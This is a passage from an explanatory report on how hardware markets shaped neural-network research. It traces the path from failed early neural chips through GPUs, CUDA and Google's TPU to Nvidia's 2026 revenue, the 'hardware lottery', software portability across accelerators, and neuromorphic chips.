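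This suggests that the original cause was a weak product. The chips sped up a task that was already fast enough for many buyers and left the rest of the work to slower software. Better networks might have changed that, but they might also have needed to be much larger. The processors in the $55,000 CNAPS system could hold only about half a million 16-bit weights, so even its owners could not easily have tested a network with tens of millions.

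Weak demand then did further damage. In September 1996, Adaptive Solutions (1996) told the US defence research agency ARPA that it had finished its contracted design work on parts of the next CNAPS chip. The company abandoned the chip within about six months. By then its quarterly spending on research and development had fallen in a year from $931,000 to $284,000, most of which went into software for reading forms.

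## How did neural networks get commercial hardware after all?

While Adaptive Solutions was cutting its research in 1996 and 1997, graphics chips, another kind of parallel chip, were starting to find a mass market. A computer game redraws around a million pixels dozens of times a second. A graphics chip can work on many pixels at once, because the colour of one seldom depends on the colour of the next, and it moves objects through the scene by multiplying small matrices. Neural networks use similar arithmetic. Gamers bought a faster graphics card every few years just to get better pictures.

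Graphics chips were cheap because so many buyers shared the fixed cost of each design. A researcher who found another use for a graphics card therefore paid almost none of the design cost.

### Opening the graphics card to other programs

Until 2007, graphics cards were awkward to use for anything but graphics. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) describes how programmers had to translate their calculations into graphical operations. In effect, they stored numbers as the colours of pixels and had the chip draw a picture that contained the answer. A few researchers ran small neural networks this way in about 2005, with modest gains in speed.

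In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers write for its graphics chips in a language much like C. Nvidia paid for the software, which later gave customers a reason not to switch to other chips. Game players were already paying for the hardware, so Nvidia could look for other buyers without recovering the whole cost of a design from the new buyers.

Researchers at Stanford soon showed what the cards could do. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used a GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 small processors and one gigabyte of memory. The US defence research agency DARPA and the Office of Naval Research funded the work. The main obstacle was the slow link between the card and the rest of the computer. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 took about 20 milliseconds, most of it spent moving the numbers. (Raina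 and colleagues put the arithmetic at 0.5% of the time, which must be too low, since it implies a speed about twenty times the card's maximum.) They got around the problem like this:

1. Copy the network's weights into the card's own memory and leave them there throughout training.
2. Send the training examples over in large batches, so that transfers are rare.
3. Give different examples to different groups of processors, and different parts of each example to the processors within a group.
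4. Copy the finished weights back at the end.

The table shows how long one layer took to learn from a million examples.

| Weights in the layer | Two-core CPU | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 13-fold |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16-fold |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68-fold |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 73-fold |

The timings reported by Raina and colleagues suggest that much of the GPU's 70-fold advantage came from a CPU program that handled large matrices inefficiently. As the advantage grew from 16-fold to 68-fold, the GPU's time per weight fell by only about 15%, while the CPU's rose to 3.5 times its earlier level. Raina and colleagues instead attribute the jump to the GPU's greater efficiency with large matrices. Whatever the cause of the jump, the GPU let them train a network with about 100 million weights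 in around a day instead of several weeks, when published networks of this type had between 1.6 and 3.8 million.

### Handwriting and photographs

Cireşan and colleagues used the same model of card to test whether deep networks worked badly or just needed more training. Researchers had found that networks with many layers seemed no better than shallow ones. Testing a large network properly would have taken weeks or months on a CPU, and spreading the job over a cluster of computers was difficult because messages between them were slow.

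Their task was to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They used ordinary backpropagation, but stretched and rotated the training images slightly before each pass, so that the network was hardly ever trained on the same image twice. The GPU ran and trained the network 40 times as fast as a CPU. The best network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights, and took 114.5 hours to train. A CPU would have taken about six months.

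The network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 for the best earlier method. A difference of four digits could easily be chance, but a plain network had at least matched much more complicated programs. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. This supports the view that poor hardware had hidden how good neural networks could be. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reported a more than 50-fold advantage for newer cards.

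The 2012 ImageNet contest was a harder test. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. The winning entry, which used a network now known as AlexNet, missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report that they trained the network, which had 60 million weights, for five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards. The 15.3% error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, but a single network still had an error rate of only 18.2%.

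The network did not fit in one card's three gigabytes of memory, so the researchers put half of its units on each of two cards. The two halves exchanged results only at certain layers to avoid constant transfers. The two-card network's five-guess error rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a smaller network on one card.

The cards were only one reason for the network's success. The contest supplied 1.2 million training photographs from a collection that people had labelled through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Krizhevsky and colleagues also used a simple function that turns negative sums into zero, which let a test network learn six times as fast as one with an older function. But they named the cards' memory and the training time as the main limits on the network's size. They expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger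 datasets to become available", and Nvidia's other customers were already paying for the faster GPUs.

### Google's forecast about voice search

Google considered special chips for its data centres as early as 2006, but did not buy or build any then. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) explains that only a few of Google's programs could use such chips, and those could run for free on spare computers the company already owned.

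In 2013, Google wanted to use neural networks for voice search. They had cut the error rate of speech recognition by 30%, the biggest gain in twenty years. Google estimated that if people spoke to the service for three minutes a day, its data centres would have to double in size. Doubling them with ordinary CPUs would have been very expensive, so Google started an urgent project to design its own chip, which was meant to do ten times as much work for the money as a GPU.

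The project began with reprogrammable logic chips, the kind Clemmensen had recommended in 1998, but the engineers dropped them because GPUs were faster. They then designed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which was working in data centres 15 months after the project began. The first TPU could only run networks that were already trained, and Google bought GPUs for the training.

### Inside the TPU

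The main part of the chip is a grid of 256 by 256 cells, each of which can multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. It computes a layer in five steps:

1. The server copies the inputs into the TPU's working memory.
2. The TPU loads a block of 65,536 weights into the grid, one for each cell. While the grid uses one block, it can load the next.
3. The inputs enter from the left and move one cell to the right on each clock cycle. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the result to the total from the cell above, and passes the new total down.
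4. Finished totals leave at the bottom. If the layer has more than 256 inputs, the TPU processes it in several blocks and adds up the totals.
5. Another circuit applies the function that turns negative totals into zero, or a similar one, and returns the results to the working memory as inputs for the next layer.

The small layer from the start of this report would need only three rows, for the inputs 2, 1 and 3, and two columns, for the outputs A and B. The inputs enter one cycle apart, so that each input meets the right total as that total moves down its column.

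| Cycle | Running total for A (weights 0.5, −1, 2) | Running total for B (weights 1, 3, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | – |
| 2 | 1 + (1 × −1) = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| 3 | 0 + (3 × 2) = 6 | 2 + (1 × 3) = 5 |
| 4 | – | 5 + (3 × −2) = −1 |

The top left cell can start on another example in cycle 2, so once the grid is full, it finishes one example per cycle, however many rows it has. The real grid runs at 700 million cycles a second, and each cell does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the grid can perform 92 trillion operations a second.

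This arrangement saves energy because reading from a large memory takes much more energy than arithmetic. The TPU reads an input once and uses it in 256 cells. It also works with 8-bit whole numbers, which are usually precise enough for running a trained network. Multiplying them takes about a sixth of the energy and chip area needed to multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers. Control circuits take up only 2% of the chip, far less than in a CPU or GPU.

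The TPU still has a von Neumann bottleneck, because its weights come from separate memory chips, which can deliver 34 billion of them a second. To keep the grid fully busy, the TPU would have to use each weight for about 1,350 examples before loading the next. But users expect an immediate answer, so there isn't time to collect that many requests. One of the networks Google tested had to respond within 7 milliseconds, which allowed batches of only 200 examples, and it ran at 13% of the chip's maximum speed.

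### How much faster was it?

Even at 13%, the TPU handled 225,000 examples a second on that network, compared with 13,461 for one of the two chips on an Nvidia K80 card and 5,482 for an Intel server processor. Jouppi and colleagues tested six networks that represented 95% of the TPU's workload, and the TPU was 1.2 to 71 times as fast as the Intel chip. Weighted by how much Google used each type of network, the TPU averaged 29 times the speed of the Intel chip and about 15 times the speed of the Nvidia chip. Per watt used by the whole server, TPUs did 17 to 34 times as much work as Intel's processors and 14 to 16 times as much as Nvidia's GPUs.

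These are Google's own measurements, and all but one of the authors had worked on the TPU. The comparison with the CPU also favours the TPU too much, because the Intel chip ran most of the networks in floating-point arithmetic. The one network that the engineers converted to 8-bit numbers ran about 3.5 times as fast. If the others had gained as much, the TPU's average advantage would have been about 8-fold. The K80 was also soon outdated. Nvidia's later P40 could perform 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half the TPU's maximum, though nobody knows how much of that speed it would have kept under Google's time limits.

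An 8-fold advantage was still large. The GPU result is more surprising, because the K80 averaged less than twice the speed of the CPU. Like the CPU, it worked most efficiently on large batches, but Google's users could not wait for large batches to accumulate. GPUs, originally developed for game graphics, were excellent for training networks but not much help with Google's immediate problem.

### A chip with one customer

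Google did not sell the TPU, so the money it saved had to cover the cost of the design. It has not published its costs, but a rough calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that a server processor costs $2,000, that a TPU with its memory costs $1,000 to make, and that one TPU replaces eight processors. Each TPU then saves 8 × $2,000 − $1,000 = $15,000, before counting electricity. The number of TPUs needed to recover the fixed cost is:

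number of TPUs = fixed cost / saving per TPU

Thompson and Spanuth estimate that designing a chip costs $30 million on an older manufacturing process and $80 million on the newest. To recover the first amount, a company would need 2,000 TPUs, which would replace 16,000 processors. To recover the second, it would need about 5,300 TPUs. A company that expected to double its data centres would have needed far more than that.

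An independent chip maker would have had a much harder time. A customer whose networks kept 48 processors busy would need only six TPUs, so the maker would have to find more than 330 such customers to sell 2,000. If it let customers keep half the savings, it would need about 670. The maker would also have to pay for the design before knowing whether anyone would buy the chips, whereas Google had estimated its own demand before it started.

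Software was also a smaller problem. Google's engineers wrote the networks in TensorFlow, Google's programming framework, and each network took between 100 and 1,500 lines of code. The same code could run on a GPU or a TPU. The rest of an application, which could be millions of lines long, stayed on the server's CPU. At Thompson and Spanuth's figure of $11 a line, rewriting 1,500 lines costs $16,500, compared with $11 million for a million lines.

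Google also received the whole benefit of its investment because it was the only user of the hardware it developed. It therefore avoided the problem that David saw in Dvorak's keyboard patent.

### The market in late 2026

By 2026 neural networks had become the main business of Nvidia, the largest GPU maker. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion, or about 93%, came from data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The data-centre figure includes some networking equipment and CPUs. Nvidia's graphics segment brought in $9.8 billion.

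| Quarter ending | Nvidia's revenue | From data centres |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $51.2 billion |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $107.6 billion |

NVIDIA (2025) published the earlier figures. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) gives the company's forecast for the following quarter as $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, without any sales of data-centre processors to China. The fixed cost of a chip is almost trivial at this scale, since even the $725 million that IBS estimates for a design on the newest process is less than 1% of one quarter's data-centre revenue. Nvidia's data-centre business now takes in roughly $27.3 million every half hour, the same amount that Adaptive Solutions lost in its first nine years.

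A little over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, $60.1 billion, came from the companies that run the largest data centres. Several of these, including Google, Amazon (with its Trainium chips) and Meta, also design their own accelerators. Nvidia's sales to the largest operators still grew by 71% in a year, while sales to its other data-centre customers, such as smaller cloud companies and manufacturers, grew by 195%. This difference is consistent with in-house chips taking some of Nvidia's business, but it could also mean that the other customers started from a lower base.

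Google now rents TPUs to other companies through its cloud service, and in 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would use many more of them. The *‘AI hardware’ directory*, an online reading list, puts the agreement at around a million TPUs and more than a gigawatt of power. In November of that year, NVIDIA announced that Anthropic would also use its systems, starting with one gigawatt. OpenAI planned to use at least ten gigawatts of NVIDIA systems. A customer the size of Anthropic can therefore use two competing kinds of accelerator at once, which suggests that it is not completely locked in to either.

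### Did buyers have to give up their old software?

The third premise of the argument for delay, that buyers would keep their old sequential software, was correct. But this did not stop people from buying graphics cards and TPUs, because both plugged into an ordinary computer.

The premise was also wrong about where demand would come from. The first people to buy a suitable chip in large numbers had no interest in neural networks. The pessimists were right for a long time about chips sold only for neural networks. Intel announced its analog chip in 1989, and Google did not start using the TPU until 2015, without offering it for sale.

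### How much of this was luck?

Graphics and neural networks need the same simple arithmetic on large amounts of data, as do video and many scientific simulations, so the match between them is no great coincidence. Hooker calls the GPU's role a fluke, and Krizhevsky and colleagues introduced the GPUs that made their network possible with the word "Luckily". They were lucky that millions of people wanted more realistic games, but another mass market for parallel chips could have served the same purpose, as Clemmensen had expected reprogrammable chips to do.

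Researchers had also put networks on reprogrammable chips and, before CUDA made it easy, on graphics cards to make them run faster. In 1995 a research project began using 25 SPERT-II workstations, which had a custom chip for speech-recognition networks. Jouppi and colleagues report that SPERT-II trained these networks 20 times as fast as an ordinary workstation. So people would probably have built neural chips even without video games, but building 25 machines for a laboratory is much easier than improving chips as fast as the computer industry does for twenty years.

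The commercial chips of the early 1990s were fast enough for some of the later experiments. Cireşan's graphics card updated up to 5 billion weights a second, only about twice the rate that McCartor had reported for eight simulated CNAPS chips in a test that suited them unusually well. Memory was the bigger problem, because holding Cireşan's largest network, with the extra copies of weights that training on CNAPS required, would have taken about 170 chips. The original system had four chips and cost $55,000, so 170 chips would have cost about $2.3 million at the same price per chip. A government laboratory could have afforded that, but it would have been risking the money on deep networks when there was little evidence that they worked.

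Large companies could have used clusters of CPUs instead. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* describes linking many machines and using GPUs as two ways to train larger networks, each with its own engineering problems. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. If each of AlexNet's two GPUs did the work of 40 CPUs, training AlexNet would have taken about 440 days on a single CPU, or about five and a half days on a cluster of 80, assuming the machines lost no time communicating. Google could have managed that easily, but few university researchers could have done it repeatedly to find out which designs worked.

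Once neural networks were good enough for voice search, Google had a strong reason to build the TPU that didn't depend on demand from computer games. That demand mattered more earlier, when nobody knew how good the networks would become. Jouppi and colleagues credit GPUs with providing enough computing to develop deep networks. Google had been discussing special chips since 2006, but it did not start designing one until those networks had given it a product whose demand it could forecast.

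## Do the chips on sale decide which AI methods are pursued?

GPUs suited neural networks well enough for researchers to find out how good large networks could be. The available chips may have suited other ideas less well. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. A good method can also lose this way, because running badly on the chips of its day makes it look much like a bad one.

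There is good evidence that unusual methods cost more to try on today's accelerators, but much less evidence that a better method has been passed over for this reason. If this happens often, the chip market affects which methods researchers develop, as well as how soon people can afford them.

### Ideas that came before their machines

Hooker's earliest case is the analytical engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837. He never built it, partly because he could not make its parts precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered its main ideas about a century later, when they had electronic components. Her main case is the neural network, which was invented decades before GPUs made it practical.

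Hooker also describes a software lottery. Until the mid-1990s most AI researchers used Lisp or Prolog, which were good for logical rules but clumsy for neural networks. She thinks this helped rule-based AI stay popular for so long. But John McCarthy had designed Lisp in the late 1950s for that kind of AI research, so researchers' preferences also shaped the language.

We recognise Babbage's engine and the neural network as unlucky ideas only because they succeeded later. It is hard to know how good a losing idea, such as Arthur's steam cars, would have become, and Hooker acknowledges this.

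Hooker's warning about the present is easier to test. She reports that a new chip takes two to three years to develop and makes economic sense only if it is used for more than three years. Designers therefore choose operations that already have commercial uses, above all matrix multiplication. This held back the technique of removing individual weights from a trained network. Removing weights can shrink a network a great deal, but the removed weights become zeros, and a grid like the TPU's takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Hooker expected chip makers to fix this soon because everyone agreed that the technique worked, but they have no such reason to build for an idea that nobody has yet shown to work.

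### Why capsule networks ran slowly

Hooker's recent example comes from Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*. They had been working on capsule networks, an image-recognition method that replaces each unit's single number with a list of numbers, called a capsule. The size of these numbers indicates how strongly a feature is present, and their proportions describe the feature. A capsule layer works like this:

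1. Each capsule multiplies its list by weights to make a separate prediction for every capsule in the next layer.
2. Each capsule in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the predictions it receives and scales the result to a length below 1.
3. Predictions that agree with the result get more weight, and the network returns to step 2, usually for three rounds in all.

The scaling function is squash(v) = |v| × v / (1 + |v|²), where |v| is the length of the vector v. For the vector (3, 4), the length is 5 and the result is about (0.58, 0.77). An ordinary network can apply its function to each number separately, but squash requires all of them at once because the length depends on every number.

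The capsule layer also has to keep far more data than an ordinary layer. *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (Nair and Jiang, 2018) describes an attempt to speed up a digit-reading network in which 1,152 capsules of 8 numbers each feed 10 capsules of 16 numbers. The predictions take 1,152 × 8 × 10 × 16, or about 1.5 million, multiplications. An ordinary layer with as many inputs and outputs would take the same number, but it could add up the products immediately and keep only 160 totals. The capsule layer has to keep all 184,320 numbers in its predictions and go through them again in every round, and moving that much data is slow on an accelerator.

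Software made the problem worse. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on an accelerator. Writing a fast kernel means deciding how to divide the work among thousands of units and which data to keep close to them. Engineers therefore tune a small number of kernels for popular operations, and researchers build everything else from those.

Barham and Isard found that capsule operations ran reasonably well on CPUs, but that researchers using accelerators had two poor options. They could ask a compiler to generate new kernels, but in a test on a standard image operation, the compiler's best kernel after an hour's search was still eight times too slow. Or they could combine existing kernels, which was easier and faster but required copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary. Barham and Isard concluded that engineers were tuning for old benchmarks and "gradually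 making it harder to explore innovative machine learning research ideas".

A small team could recover some of the lost speed. Nair and Jiang, both at Princeton, made a capsule network train 2.2 times as fast as the most popular PyTorch version and run 3.8 times as fast once trained. Part of the gain came from better use of ordinary PyTorch code. But when they tried to generate a kernel for one of the main capsule operations, the tuning program kept hanging.

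Capsule networks may also have failed because the idea itself was flawed. Their supposed advantage was that they would represent an object as a tree of parts and smaller parts. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) found no such tree and argued that the networks most likely could not work beyond toy problems. If that is right, better chips would mainly have helped researchers give up sooner, since slow hardware can delay the experiments that show an idea doesn't work.

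### Moving a program to another chip

*The Grand Illusion* (2023), by Mince, Dinh and colleagues including Hooker, measured how much software works on more than one kind of chip. The group studied TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX, three popular frameworks for programming neural networks. For each, they chose the 20 most-used functions and a random sample of common and rare ones, over 60 in total. They ran the frameworks' own tests for these functions on an Nvidia GPU and a Google TPU. The table shows how many functions failed at least one test.

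| Framework | Failed on the GPU | Failed on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

The most common reason a function failed was that nobody had written the operation for that chip. Popular functions did no better. On the TPU, 46% of PyTorch's top 20 failed. The sample had only 63 PyTorch functions, so the true failure rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

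Of the PyTorch functions that worked on both chips, 81% were more than ten times slower on the TPU than on the GPU. One sorting function took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 on the TPU. Such tiny tests exaggerate the problem because long training runs can spread start-up costs over many hours, a difference Mince and colleagues acknowledge. The results for JAX show that the TPU itself was not the cause. Google had designed JAX with TPUs in mind, and 92% of its functions ran faster on the TPU than on the GPU.

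Newer results are better for some chips. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, assembled 100,000 artificial networks from pieces of about 4,000 real ones and ran them on five makers' chips. AMD's chip accelerated all 488 PyTorch operations that Nvidia's did, and its outputs matched Nvidia's 99.8% of the time. Huawei's supported 17% fewer operations, and its outputs matched 95% of the time, while Apple's supported 34% fewer and matched 86%.

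Google has also replaced its old software for running PyTorch on TPUs. According to *TorchTPU* (Basile, Voznesensky and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google employees, the 2020 version required changes to the program, compiled slowly and could not carry out each operation as soon as the program reached it. The last limitation was serious, since about 97% of the research projects that Wen and colleagues surveyed used PyTorch only by running operations immediately. Google tested the new version on 4,917 published models, and 98% of the most popular ones ran without crashing.

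This figure does not show that the failure rate has fallen from 44% to 2%, because Mince and colleagues tested individual functions, including rare ones, whereas Google tested whole models that many people already use. Google has a strong commercial reason to make those models work. A researcher with a new method may need an operation that no popular model contains, so the new software helps such researchers much less than it helps people who want to switch chips.

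### Why transformers suit parallel chips

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the network design behind today's language models. It displaced recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and keep a running memory of it. A recurrent network can't process the thousandth word until it has processed the 999 before it.

A transformer compares every word directly with the others and combines information from the most relevant ones. During training the whole text is available from the start, so the chip can make all the comparisons at once. Suppose a text has 1,000 words and the network represents each as a list of 1,000 numbers:

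- A simple recurrent layer multiplies each new word by a million weights and its memory by another million. This takes two billion multiplications for the text, and the half that involve the memory must happen in 1,000 successive steps.
- A transformer's comparison layer applies four million weights to each word, which takes four billion multiplications. Comparing the words and combining the results takes one billion each. The total is six billion, but the layer needs only a few successive stages.

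The transformer does three times as much arithmetic as the recurrent network but still finishes much sooner on a chip with thousands of arithmetic units. It also applies each weight to more words at once. The first TPU needed about 1,350 uses of each weight to stay busy. A transformer can reach that number with two texts of 1,000 words, but a recurrent network would need to process about 1,350 texts at once for its memory weights.

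Most of this advantage disappears when a transformer generates text, because each new word depends on the previous one and the network has to produce them in order. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that arithmetic speed limits a language model while it reads a prompt, and memory speed limits it while it generates text. GPUs are therefore much better suited to reading prompts than to generating text.

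### Was the transformer lucky?

A transformer also has an advantage that does not depend on the chip. If the last word of a long passage refers to the first, a recurrent network has to carry the information through every word in between, while a transformer can compare the two words directly. In 2020, OpenAI researchers compared transformers with recurrent networks of the same size. Both predicted words near the start of a passage about equally well, but the transformers were better at predicting later ones.

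The transformer succeeded partly on merit, but it became dominant through very large training runs, which were practical only because it used parallel chips so well. Nobody has spent comparable sums on the older recurrent networks, so we cannot be sure how good they would have become.

The transformer also depends less on a specific kind of parallel chip than the word "lottery" suggests, because it benefits from GPUs, TPUs and most of their rivals. If only sequential processors had been on sale, the transformer's need for three times as much arithmetic would have been a handicap, and researchers with a fixed budget might reasonably have stayed with recurrent networks for short texts.

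### The cost of leaving Nvidia

Most neural-network software was developed around Nvidia's CUDA. In 2014 Nvidia added cuDNN, a library of fast kernels for common operations, and nearly all popular frameworks came to depend on it. CUDA becomes more useful as more people adopt it, which is the kind of increasing returns that Arthur modelled.

Golden and colleagues tested accelerators from Cerebras, SambaNova, Groq, Intel and Google against GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. With a small language model and few simultaneous requests, Cerebras took 23% as long per word as Nvidia's H100, Groq 30% and SambaNova 49%. But Groq supported only a few hundred of PyTorch's more than 3,000 operations. Getting a Llama language model to run on nine racks of Groq hardware took about a year and a half, and only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand worked.

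Compiling a model for Groq's chips could take 75 minutes. A company that serves the same model to millions of people rarely has to recompile it, but the delay makes the chip almost useless for a researcher who changes the network several times a day. Leaving CUDA is therefore hardest for the people most likely to try a new method.

Rival makers also have to compete for parts. SK Hynix, one of three companies that make the stacked memory in most large accelerators, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its output for 2026. Groq avoids this shortage by keeping all its data on the chip, but each chip holds only 0.23 gigabytes, compared with 80 for an H100. Golden and colleagues calculate that a typical large model needs between 2 and 576 accelerators, depending on the kind of accelerator. At the high end of that range, communication between chips cancels much of Groq's speed advantage.

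In December 2025 Groq announced that it had licensed its technology to Nvidia and that its founder, Jonathan Ross, would join Nvidia. CNBC put the price at about $20 billion. The deal weakens Groq as an independent rival to Nvidia, but gives its unusual chip design a much richer backer. Customers are still buying alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Golden and colleagues mention OpenAI's plan to use six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, and in January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing from Cerebras.

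### Chips for a single kind of network

Some companies have gone further and designed chips that can run only transformers. Etched, a Californian start-up, announced one called Sohu in 2024. Taalas, a Canadian company, builds the weights of a single model into the silicon. Its first chip, announced in February 2026, runs a small Llama model that Meta had released 19 months earlier. Taalas says it can adapt the chip to another model in about two months by changing only two of the chip's layers.

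Chips specialised for one AI method are efficient, but their sales depend on that method staying in use. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that buyers move to a different kind of network. If a chip takes two years to design and must then sell for three, the chance that its market lasts long enough is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. *Coco*, a paper on AI tools for chip designers, reports that a generation of data-centre accelerators requires committing billions of dollars years before anyone uses it.

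Researchers can still train new kinds of network on GPUs, but a transformer-only chip raises the standard a new method has to meet. If the chip makes transformers ten times cheaper to run, a rival method that used to cost the same has to be good enough to justify costing ten times as much.

### Cheaper software and redesigned methods

Better compilers can make it easier to switch chips. Meta engineers used one to generate kernels automatically for the company's own accelerator. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) reports that the kernels passed 94.5% of tests based on the operations in ten of Meta's models, and that most failures came from limits of the chip. In *Meganeura* (2026), which tested only five workloads, a system that avoids CUDA matched PyTorch's speed on AMD hardware but was 1.4 to 3.4 times slower at training on Apple hardware.

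AI systems can also write kernels. *KernelGenBench* (2026) tested this with 110 operations on six makers' chips. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, got between 83% and 96% of them right, depending on the chip. Its kernels ran at 86% of the reference speed on Nvidia's hardware and at 18% on one other platform. Even slow kernels may be fast enough for experiments with a new method, and researchers can leave the tuning until the method has proved useful.

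Researchers can also change the method to suit the chip. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) compares 1,942 designs for language models that run on a user's own device. The best design, especially how much of the network it used for each word, depended on the hardware's limits. Programs written for GPUs are often tailored to the hardware too, and Basile and colleagues warn that a model moved to a TPU with a one-line change will run but may not reach full speed.

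Recurrent networks show how far such a redesign can go. Some newer ones, such as Mamba, which appeared in 2023, update their memory by a simpler rule:

new memory = a × old memory + b

Here a and b depend on the current word. Two consecutive updates can be merged into one. If the first has a = 0.5 and b = 2, and the second has a = 0.5 and b = 4, the merged update is 0.25 × old memory + 5. Starting from a memory of 8, the separate updates give 6 and then 7, and the merged one gives 7 directly. A parallel chip can merge all neighbouring pairs at once, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, which lets it process 1,000 words in about ten rounds.

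The redesigned networks cannot compute some things that older recurrent networks can, because the older ones apply a more complicated function to the memory after every word. These updates do not merge, so the older networks still have to take their 1,000 steps one at a time.

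## Why is the market for brain-like chips still small?

Recurrent networks became competitive again after researchers redesigned them to suit parallel chips. Neuromorphic engineers instead design chips to suit the brain's methods. They have done so since the 1980s and still sell very little. *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence* cites an estimate by the market-research firm Yole Group that neuromorphic sensors and processors together brought in $28 million worldwide in 2024. That is slightly less than the $30 million that Thompson and Spanuth give as the cost of designing one specialised chip.

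Estimates of this market are unreliable. *Photonic‐Enabled Energy‐Efficient Transparent Neuromorphic Computing Devices* gives $4.2 billion for 2022, about 150 times the smaller estimate of roughly $28 million, presumably because it counts many more products. The smaller figure is easier to believe, since a single sale worth a few million dollars was still news in late 2026. Sales would have to almost double every year to reach Yole's forecast of $822 million by 2029.

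### How spikes save energy

A spiking unit fires only when enough pulses arrive close together. Suppose its threshold is 1 and it keeps 90% of its total from one time step to the next. Two inputs, X and Y, each have a weight of 0.6.

| Time step | Event | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X spikes | 0.6 |
| 2 | Nothing | 0.54 |
| 3 | Y spikes | 0.486 + 0.6 = 1.086, so the unit fires and returns to 0 |

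If Y had spiked two steps later, the total would have reached only 0.994 and the unit would have stayed silent.

*Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (Pierro, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Intel's Loihi 2 chip runs a sparse linear recurrent neural network. The chip has 120 small cores, each with its own memory.

1. A unit that fires sends a short message to the cores that hold its targets.
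2. Those cores look up the weight of each connection in their own memory and add it to the target's total.
3. Each core updates its units and checks which have reached the threshold. No core starts the next time step until all have finished.
4. Units that have reached the threshold send messages of their own. The others send nothing.

Sending messages and looking up weights is most of the work, and the chip does it only when a unit fires. An ordinary chip does a million multiplications for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. If only 20 of the inputs spike, a spiking chip does 20,000 additions. But a spiking network may need many time steps to reach an answer, and after 50 steps like this one it has done a million additions as well. The saving in operations disappears when:

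share of inputs that spike × number of time steps = 1

An addition still takes less energy than a multiplication, and the weights travel a much shorter distance. Loihi 2 can also send whole numbers instead of bare pulses, which lets it run an ordinary network in a single pass.

### From an artificial retina to a billion units

The equations for charged particles moving through a nerve cell resemble those for current in a transistor at very low voltage, as Furber (2023) explains in *Digital neuromorphic technology*. Carver Mead's group at Caltech started from this similarity, which meant that an analog circuit could imitate nerve tissue directly. In the late 1980s Mead built artificial retinas and cochleas that, according to *Neuromorphic algorithms for brain implants*, kept memory and processing in the same place.

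Most of the larger chips since then have been digital. Furber, who led the work on SpiNNaker, points out that digital designs can use the newest manufacturing processes and behave the same way every time, although analog circuits are inherently more energy-efficient. Tobi Delbruck, a neuromorphic engineer at ETH Zurich, says in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back".

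IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, has a million digital units and 256 million connections, and runs on 65 milliwatts. IBM has since retired it. The company's later NorthPole chip is closer to an AI accelerator. It keeps memory next to the arithmetic but has no spiking units, so *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a 2025 review in Nature by Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, leaves it out of its history of neuromorphic systems.

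A Loihi 2 chip holds up to about a million units. Intel's largest machine, Hala Point, combines 1,152 of these chips and has 1.15 billion units, about 1% of the number of neurons Bostrom assumed for the brain. SpiNNcloud, a company in Dresden, has announced a machine with 5.2 billion units, based on the SpiNNaker2 chip.

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) compares several of these chips with Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU.

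| Chip | Area | Power | Peak operations per second | Operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker2 | 9 mm² | 0.72 W | 4.6 trillion | 6.4 trillion |
| Loihi 2 | 31 mm² | 2.26 W | 33.9 trillion | 15 trillion |
| HERMES (IBM, analog) | 144 mm² | 6.49 W | 63.1 trillion | 9.8 trillion |
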